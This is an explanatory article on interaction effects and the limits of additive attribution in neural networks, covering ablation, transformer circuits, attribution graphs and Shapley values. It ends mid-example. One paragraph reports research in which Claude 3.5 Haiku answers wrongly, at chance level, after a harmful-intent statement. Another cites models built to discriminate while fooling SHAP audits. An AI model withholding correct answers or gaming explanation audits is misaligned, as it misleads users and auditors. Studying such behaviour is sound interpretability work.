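# Interaction effects and the limits of additive attribution in neural networks

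## What does it mean to split a model's output among its parts?

Attribution in neural networks means giving each part of a network, or of its input, a number that measures how much that part contributed to a particular output. The parts can be words in a prompt, pixels in an image, or components inside the network. For input features alone, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites 56 papers that introduce a method of this kind.

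Most of these methods are additive, meaning they treat the effect of a group of parts as the sum of the effects of its members. This takes only one number per part and is correct when the parts work independently, but often they don't. One part may matter only while another is active, or may take over when another is gone. The joint effect that the separate numbers miss is called an interaction. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an example in their post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. A classifier decides whether a long sentence is in French. Swapping any one word for an English word doesn't change the answer, so a word-by-word test gives every word a score near zero, although the words together determine the answer. They point out that anyone who leaves interactions unmeasured is assuming that they are zero.

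### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation from a perspective introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

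A layer adds to the stream in two stages. First, its attention heads move information from one word to another. Each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. Modern models also rescale the stream to a standard size before each stage.

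After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can credit or remove, such as a head, a neuron or an MLP layer. Components add their outputs to the stream, so if the last rescaling is held fixed, the logits of a single run are a sum with a term for each head, each MLP layer and the original token vector. Additive attribution looks natural for this reason, but removing an early head also changes later terms, because a head in the ninth layer, for example, computes its term from a stream to which eight layers have already added.

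Much of the research studies how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. They mainly measure the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since softmax exponentiates, a difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John".

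Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The intact model's logit difference varies with the prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2.57 with the same model and task. A drop of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without the intact value from the same experiment.

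### Removing a part means replacing it

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation, the value it computes on a given input, with a value they choose. They have to supply some value because later layers do arithmetic on whatever a head adds to the stream.

The simplest replacement for a component's activation is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found that it gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar of the sentence but remove the information that one name occurred twice. A third option, resampling, inserts the activation from another input drawn at random. A fourth inserts the activation from a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original only in the detail under study.

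The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment removes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it identifies components that process the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian translation identifies components that carry the language of the prompt. The same head can have a large effect in one of these experiments and almost none in the other.

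Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component contributed. To keep spoofing small, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they call optimal ablation. For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. No constant carries information about the input, so the excess damage under the other methods must come from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage that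 the usual methods record.

When whole groups of components are replaced, the conclusion can depend on the replacement values. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tests a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and a set of components that appeared to carry each prediction. Removing the set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values, so the three methods agreed reasonably well. Keeping only the set and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Oskin attributes the misleadingly high 33% to the many components that push against the predicted token, because zeros remove their effect and so help preserve the prediction even when the kept set is poor.

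### The output as a function of what remains

Suppose a researcher has chosen a replacement value and a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. For any set of components S, let v(S) be the output when the components in S keep their own activations and all the others under study receive replacements. The intact model gives v(all), and replacing everything under study gives v(none). Sarpong and Commey define the same kind of function for input features and call it a value function. They distinguish between filling in the absent features from a fixed reference, drawing them from a reference distribution, and averaging over inputs consistent with the remaining features. If the features are correlated, the last two methods generally give different functions v, and so different attributions for the same prediction.

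The function is additive if each component i has a number a(i) such that

v(S) = v(none) + the sum of a(i) over the components i in S

for every set S. The words "every set" carry the weight. It is always possible to find numbers that add up to v(all) − v(none); one can divide the total into equal shares. Many attribution methods guarantee a correct total, a property called completeness, and that guarantee leaves open whether the numbers predict what happens when only some of the components are in place.

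Where v is not additive, one can write down exactly what is missing. For a single component A, take the gain from adding it to nothing:

I(A) = v(A) − v(none).

For a pair, take the joint gain and subtract the two single gains:

I(A,B) = v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

For three components, subtract from the joint gain all three single terms and all three pairwise terms. What remains is the effect of the trio that no smaller group accounts for. The general rule, the Möbius transform, is

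I(T) = the sum, over all subsets S of T, of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S),

where |T| is the number of components in T. Adding up v(none) and the terms for all non-empty subsets of S gives back v(S) exactly. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, prove this for words in a prompt and all the ways of masking them. In their example "He is a green hand", the pair "green" and "hand" has a term of its own, because together the words mean a beginner. An additive function is one in which every term for two or more components is zero. Other sciences have long had the same idea; *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) gives synergy, epistasis and cumulants among its names.

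The decomposition loses nothing because it includes every subset of components, but this also makes it laborious to compute and read. Each of n components is either in or out, so there are 2^n values of v to measure and as many terms to read. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, twenty have over a million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43. Stopping at pairs leaves 10,296 interactions among those heads, and triples add another 487,344. As a first check that takes little compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a group of components together and comparing the result with the sum of the single ablations. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but doesn't locate it. Because interactions of opposite sign may cancel, a match is weaker evidence that there are none.

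The replacement value also affects how much of the output counts as interaction, even when the function stays the same. MacLeod and colleagues work through the product of two inputs. In a numerical version, let the output be x times y, with both equal to 3. If the replacement is 0, keeping either input alone gives 0 and keeping both gives 9, so the whole output is interaction. If the replacement is 2, replacing both inputs gives 4, keeping either one alone gives 6, and keeping both gives 9. The interaction is then 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1, out of a total gain of 5.

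### Three games with two parts

Three small games with two components, A and B, cover the main cases. In each, the output is 0 when both are absent and 1 when both are present.

| Game | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Interaction, counting gain from addition | Interaction, counting damage from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
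| Sum | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the same relations for a component that receives signals from several others, and call them AND, OR and ADDER gates. The French sentence example resembles an OR gate, and the green hand example resembles an AND gate.

The gain column follows from the pairwise formula. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for AND, because neither component achieves anything alone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR, because each component gains 1 alone and the pair also gains only 1. The signs swap if we instead measure the damage from removing components from the intact model. In the AND game, removing A, B, or both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR game, removing either component alone does no damage and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the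 interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

Qin and colleagues count upwards from the fully masked input, while Gong and colleagues count damage downwards from the intact model. Reversing every sign doesn't convert one convention to the other, because with three components the third-order term is +1 for both AND and OR under either convention. In larger networks, a pairwise term also describes two components with all the others absent when counted upwards, but with all the others present when counted downwards.

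It is safer to describe an interaction as redundancy or synergy than by its sign, because the sign depends on how one counts. Two components are redundant when either can produce the effect alone, so removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each separately. They are synergistic when they produce an effect together that neither produces alone. OR is therefore redundancy and AND is synergy under either sign convention.

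The label for an interaction, such as AND or OR, depends on which state of a component counts as "present". *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) shows algebraically that exchanging the present and masked states turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction with a minus sign in front. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, reaches a similar conclusion using interventions on logic gates. If the inputs of an OR gate are usually off, either one can switch the output on, so control over the output is redundant. If they are usually on, both generally have to be switched off to change the output, so control is joint. In a removal experiment, the present state is the component's activation on the prompt under study.

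### The scale of the output

An interaction can also come from the units used to measure the output. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits both start at 0. Two components each add 2 to the first token's logit, and the second token's logit stays fixed. The components are additive in logits, because together they add 4. In probability, the first token starts at 0.50, rises to 0.88 with either component alone, and reaches 0.98 with both. Adding both gains of 0.38 to the starting probability would give 1.26, which is above the maximum of 1. The interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, so the components look redundant when the output is measured in probability.

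If the logit starts at −4 instead, the probability is 0.02 with neither component, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so the interaction is +0.28. The two components now look synergistic, even though each has the same effect on the logit as before.

Right-or-wrong scoring distorts more crudely. A pass mark of 0.75 turns the sum game into AND, because one half fails and 1 passes, while a pass mark of 0.25 turns it into OR.

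Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because components add to the residual stream, and a logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. Probability is less regular, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A logit difference also cancels whatever raises both names' logits equally. However, it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit didn't rise, so they advise checking the two logits separately. Qin and colleagues use a related scale, the log odds of the correct token.

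The choice of output measure affects published findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced MLP activations in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. They used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects were concentrated at the last token of the subject's name. With the same method of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured effects in probability and 1.22 when they used logit difference.

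However, no change of scale makes AND or OR additive. In the AND game, v(A) and v(B) both equal v(none), so each component alone has an effect of zero on any scale that keeps equal values equal. An additive account must then give the pair an effect of zero too, but the pair moves the output from its lowest value to its highest. The same argument applies to OR if we start from the intact model and remove components.

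## What does a linear decomposition of a transformer leave out?

Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, researchers can ask how far each term pushes the model towards its answer. This method, direct logit attribution, needs only one run of the model. On the IOI prompt about Mary and John, it has four steps:

1. Record the vector c(i) that each component i wrote at the last position.
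2. Record σ, the number by which the last normalisation divides the stream.
3. Take the answer direction d, which is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John".
4. Credit each component with (c(i) · d) / σ, where the dot product measures how far the component wrote along the answer direction.

Apart from constant terms in the model's weights, the credits add up to that run's logit difference. Using a credit to predict what would happen without the component also requires assuming that σ would stay the same. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to transformers trained on two copying tasks, describes the fixed scale as an approximation.

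### The normalisation scale

A small example shows what can go wrong. Component a writes the vector (3,0) and component b writes (0,4). The model divides their sum by its length, and the score is the projection of the result onto the answer direction (1,0).

| Components kept | Sum | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (3,4) | 5 | 0.6 |
| a only | (3,0) | 3 | 1.0 |
| b only | (0,4) | 4 | 0 |

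Direct logit attribution assigns the whole score of 0.6 to a and nothing to b, since b writes nothing along the answer direction. Yet removing b raises the score to 1.0, because b lengthens the vector and so reduces a's contribution. If we set the score to 0 when both are absent, the interaction is 0.6 − 1.0 − 0 + 0 = −0.4, which no division of the 0.6 between a and b can show.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. They calculated each attention head's exact direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream, recomputing the normalisation and noting the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 text sequences, direct logit attribution missed this effect by 49% of its average size. They then replaced the varying scale with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, while training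 the model further so that it could adapt. This reduced the error to exactly zero, and the model predicted text only slightly worse than before. A control model with the same further training but with its normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so the normalisation accounts for the whole error.

The 49% applies to single logits, and the error may be smaller for logit differences. A 1% change in scale moves a logit of 50 by 0.5 but a logit difference of 3.56 by only about 0.04. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found little trouble with linear decomposition in a task where GPT-2 completes a date range with a later year. They checked their projections onto the logits by intervening on the direct route from each neuron to the output, and the two sets of results differed only in magnitude. Intervening on ten neurons of one MLP layer together gave the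 same result as adding up their separate effects.

Even an exact direct effect leaves out how later layers would respond. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons free space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what is already there. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case of this in a four-layer transformer. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head reads that output and cancels it. Direct logit attribution credits the two heads with +2 and −2. If we remove the early head, the later one has nothing to cancel, and the logit difference doesn't change. The paper recommends testing prompts with different correct answers, because spurious credits tend to average out, and also using activation patching, which captures indirect effects as well.

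### Freezing attention and the MLP gates

Direct logit attribution identifies the components that contributed directly to the answer, but not where the information they used came from. To trace that information further back, researchers have to handle every non-linear step along the way: the normalisation before each layer, the softmax that sets the attention weights, and the non-linear function in each MLP neuron. They usually freeze these steps at their values from the original run.

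Elhage and colleagues justify a linear decomposition of attention by separating two jobs that a head does. The query-key (QK) circuit decides which positions the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit decides what it copies from them and how that affects the output. They imagine running the model twice, recording all the attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. In a transformer with only attention layers, and with normalisation set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

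The argument for freezing attention patterns is that it splits one hard question into two easier ones: what the model does given where its heads attend, and why they attend there. Nothing is lost if both are answered. A researcher who answers only the first can describe the run correctly, but cannot say how the output would change if removing a component also changed where the heads attend.

MLP neurons raise the same problem. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as an AND gate when x and y are each 0 or 1. When both are 1, the neuron is on, so its frozen version is x + y − 1. Both versions output 1 on the intact input and 0 if either x or y is removed. If both are removed, the real neuron outputs 0, but the frozen version outputs −1 because freezing has turned the AND gate into a sum.

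### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, makes the most developed use of freezing. It traces computation through features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any given input.

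With 10 million features, the substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The analysis of each prompt therefore uses a corrected version of the substitute, which adds a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong and freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales. This version reproduces every activation and logit of the original run exactly.

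Between any two features the frozen model is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the authors prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

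One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoting its own first letter, and these converge on a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The authors suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't show.

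The paper also tests whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in magnitude. The paper suggests that the cause may be the missing normalisation, the step that raised the score from 0.6 to 1.0 in the small example.

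The correction terms also have no explanation of their own, and they made up almost the whole graph for a malware request disguised with odd capital letters. The graph shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that others have switched off. For example, the model has features for declining to answer, which it suppresses when a name is familiar. An explanation of a made-up answer therefore has to include why those features were inactive.

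Frozen attention is the most important limitation here. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that it did so because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the heads attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed the word "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

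### Attention scores are sums over pairs

To decide how much to attend from one position to another, a head computes a score from the residual streams at both. The current position supplies the query and the other position supplies the key. If q(1), q(2) and so on are the feature vectors that make up the stream at the query position, and k(1), k(2) and so on are those at the key position, then

score = the sum, over all pairs i and j, of q(i)ᵀ W k(j),

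where W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each term needs both of its features. Set either one to zero and the term disappears, as in the AND game. The attention score is therefore a sum, but a sum of interactions, and there is no general way to rewrite it as one number per feature. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs to consider for one pair of positions.

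In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) study why attention heads attend where they do, which the first graphs left unexplained. They find features in the residual stream at every layer, rank the query-key feature pairs by their contribution to an attention score, and calculate how much of each graph edge passes through each head. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features on the second "Aunt" with a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed that key feature in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads at once, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

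In a second example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The combination of yellow and banana raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while red and banana did the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares. The heads seem to test directly whether the two features fit together, so crediting "banana" and "yellow" separately would miss what the heads compute.

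The same method helped explain a case in which a model withholds correct answers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee, Wang and Batson gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model still appeared to register the right answer, because in 93% of cases a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally fetch the correct option no longer attended to it reliably.

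The researchers traced this to a negative interaction that lowered the attention score. It occurred between key features that detect harm and a query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs, while the refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which suggests that the effect comes from attention rather than a refusal mechanism elsewhere in the model.

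The account is still incomplete. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option, which should also have restored the answers, didn't do so consistently. The team calls the work preliminary and reports that parts of the activations that its features don't capture also interact with the refusal feature.

Explaining a position's attention score doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all positions. For example, a feature that adds 2 to every position's score changes no attention weight. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding which competing positions matter. Their method also loses the linear edges through MLP layers that the transcoder provided.

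Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) deal with the competition directly in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split each score exactly into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. They then use integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, to rank these contributions by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, and remove them in order until the head stops attending. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for softmax. On the IOI task, the new version reduced the average circuit from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 small, and from 688 to 87 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. They conclude that many of the discarded components were spurious for the attention they had traced. The new version also defines its candidate contributions more narrowly, so replacing the linear stand-in may not explain the whole reduction.

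### One graph for attention and MLPs

Attribution graphs freeze attention and leave its causes for a separate analysis. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, put attention and its causes into a single linear graph. They observe that attention heads and MLP layers both use a set of weights to select from a set of values. A head selects positions to read from, and an MLP layer selects neurons, each with its own output direction. Their method keeps these selections as they were in the original run and needs no interventions, gradients or extra training.

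The method starts with the credits from direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that supplied its input. At an attention head, it splits the credit equally among the query, the key and the value. The equal split is a convention, because a query-key product needs both factors and the run doesn't determine how much of the product to credit to each. The paper reports that its results are stable across the alternative settings tested.

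They validated the graph in three ways. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they cut off a component's output from all later attention layers or all later MLPs and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Within each layer, the graph's scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with that damage. On the IOI task, they looked for three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. The expected heads appeared at least 95% of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better. The graph's scores for input tokens predicted which tokens matter at least as well as three existing methods did.

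The IOI ranking excluded the first layer, and including it makes some of the ranks worse. Components in that layer receive high credit on every prompt. The paper compares IOI prompts with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Known circuit components in the third to seventh layers appeared 30–70 percentage points less often on the prompts without a repeated name, while those in the first layer appeared about as often on both. It concludes that the first layer acts like a constant added to every prompt, and that a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect.

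Part of this difference comes from the choice of replacement value. Wang and colleagues' interventions used activations from another prompt, so a component that writes the same output on both prompts shows no effect, however much the model relies on it. The graph measures everything a component added in this run, while patching measures only what it added because of the difference between the two prompts. Without a suitable second prompt, the graph alone can't separate these two contributions, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein say this is the case for the date-range completion task.

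### Influence without the function

Even an accurate graph of this kind shows only how strongly one node influenced another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone, because it omits the function that connects the nodes.

Suppose a node z depends on x and y, which are both 1. The functions z = x + y and z = xy + 1 both give 2. If an edge's strength is the activation of the source times the rate at which z changes with it, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs, the edges from x and y each have strength 1 under both functions. Setting just one of x and y to 0 gives z = 1 under both functions. Only setting both to 0 distinguishes the functions, because x + y then gives 0 and xy + 1 gives 1.

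Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weight matrices, instead of its activations, into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They train the split so that, on any input, few pieces matter and the rest can be removed in any combination, including those that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

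One case study allows a small test of additivity. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one important piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The single drops add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability, while the joint drop is 0.501, so the pieces interact strongly when the effect is measured in probability. In log odds, the single drops are 1.86 and 1.32, for a total of 3.19, and the joint drop is 3.22, so the two pieces are almost perfectly additive even though one partly feeds the other. Nearly all of the apparent interaction therefore comes from measuring in probability rather than log odds, though this is only one pair of pieces on one prompt.

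Bushnaq and colleagues looked for interactions more widely in the MLP neurons, where pieces that feed the same neuron can affect one another through its non-linear function. They scored each pair of pieces by how much the two connect to the same neurons and how often they are active together. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below a piece's score with itself. Many of the high scores came from pieces that already belonged to the same group, or from a few pieces that interact with nearly everything. The second layer had more interactions. The researchers had expected some separation, because unrelated computations that share neurons would otherwise corrupt each other's results. They call the measure crude, and it doesn't capture how much an interaction at a neuron changes the model's output.

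The results were less encouraging in a harder test, where Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversarial search look for harmful combinations among the pieces their method had marked as unimportant for an input. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the original output and the new one, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, which means the predictions had changed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such combinations are rare and may not matter in practice, but they don't yet know how much robustness an explanation needs.

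## What do Shapley values do with interactions?

A linear decomposition assigns credit from a single run, so it doesn't show how the parts would behave in other combinations. Shapley values take every combination into account. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. In machine learning, the players are usually a model's input features, and the earnings are its prediction. Interactions affect the values, but each part still gets a single number, and very different interactions can produce the same numbers.

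### Averaging over every order

Suppose the parts join one at a time, in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins. With n parts, this is

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list four properties that no other division satisfies together:

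- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all) − v(none), which is completeness under another name.
- Dummy: a part that never changes the output, whatever it joins, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference get equal values.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values in those two.

These properties also settle what happens to interactions. Imagine a game with a single Möbius term, where the output is I(T) if every part in T is present and 0 otherwise. Parts outside T are dummies and get zero. The members of T all play the same role, so they must divide I(T) equally. Every game is a sum of such terms, so linearity gives

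φ(i) = the sum, over all sets T that contain i, of I(T) / |T|.

Shapley values give each part its own term in full, half of each pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend this description to readers new to the subject.

In the AND game, the only term is the pair's interaction of 1, so A and B get 1/2 each. In the OR game, each part gets 1 for its effect alone plus half of the pair's interaction of −1, which is again 1/2. In the sum game, each part gets its own 1/2.

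| Game | Gain from adding A to nothing | Damage from removing A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two parts, the Shapley value of each is the average of the gain from adding it alone and the damage from removing it when both are present. The difference between the gain and the damage is the interaction, and averaging removes it, so synergy, redundancy and independence all look the same. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the OR game to prove that Shapley values don't detect redundancy. The paper is about whether an organisation that runs many models could replace one with the others. Two interchangeable models would each get a Shapley value of 1/2, although the organisation could drop either one without losing anything.

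Shapley values improve on one-at-a-time tests in one respect, because they also count what a word adds when most of the others are missing. The word-by-word test gave every word of the French sentence zero. With Shapley values, if twenty words play symmetrical roles, each gets a twentieth of the total. This shows that the words are involved, but not that they can substitute for one another.

### Integrated gradients

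Integrated gradients is a widely used method for models with a gradient, and it treats the simplest interactions in the same way. It moves in a straight line from a reference input b, often all zeros, to the actual input x, and gives feature i the credit

(x(i) − b(i)) × the average, along the line, of the rate at which f changes with feature i.

For f = x1x2, with the reference at (0,0) and the input at (1,1), the output changes with x1 at the rate t at each point (t,t) on the line from the reference to the input. The average of t between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so x1 gets 1/2, and so does x2. For x1 + x2 − x1x2, a smooth version of OR, the rate is 1 − t, which also averages 1/2. The sum (x1 + x2)/2 gives 1/2 to each variable too, so the attributions are again the same for all three games.

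The two methods can differ on less symmetric functions. For x1 times the square of x2, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, because the output is more sensitive to x2 along the line. Shapley values with a replacement of zero give 1/2 to each, because they only use the function's values with each input set to 0 or 1, where it is an AND gate. Both divisions add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to judge which is better.

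### What SHAP puts in place of absent features

SHAP, a tool Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, defines v(S) with background data, such as a sample of training examples. It keeps the features in S at their actual values, fills in the others from the background examples and averages the predictions. When S is empty, this gives the average prediction, so SHAP values explain the difference between a prediction and that average.

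In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) distinguish a conditional version, in which the filled-in values depend on the values of the features in S, from an interventional version, in which they don't. SHAP's definition is conditional, but its general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes features are independent and so in effect computes the interventional version.

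Suppose a lending model uses income and ignores postcode, but postcode predicts income. Conditional Shapley values give postcode some of the credit, while interventional Shapley values give it none. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may prefer the conditional values, and an engineer who wants to know what the model computes may prefer the interventional ones.

Conditional values also depend on which features someone chooses to list. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues start with features A and B and add a third, C, that always equals B. The predictions stay the same, but A's credit can change. By their formulas, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the AND game, falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the OR game and stays at 1/2 in the sum game. The change is a sixth of the interaction between A and B, so duplicating B changes A's credit only if the two interact.

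The interventional version has a different weakness, which is that it tests the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. If one feature is defined as the product of two others, replacing it alone produces an impossible case, and the model's output on such cases affects the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

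Choices like these help explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Heads and neurons as players

The players in Shapley's formula can be attention heads or neurons instead of inputs, with v(S) as the output when everything outside S is ablated. The version for neurons is called Neuron Shapley. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have far too many subsets to measure, but a researcher can estimate the values by drawing random orders, restoring the heads one at a time and averaging the change in output from each head. Each order takes about 144 runs per prompt, so 1,000 orders take about 144,000.

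For two redundant heads, Shapley values of 1/2 each are better evidence that both are involved than the zeros from single ablations, but they don't mean that ablating one head halves the effect.

The formula also gives equal total weight to every size of S. Half of the weight in a head's Shapley value therefore comes from contexts in which fewer than 72 of the other 143 heads are intact, and a model that damaged may hardly perform the task. Oskin's experiments with small sets of components also showed how much the result can then depend on the replacement values.

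### When contributions cancel

Interactions can also make an important feature's credit disappear. *Shapley Residuals* gives the example of an admissions model with the score

f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd,

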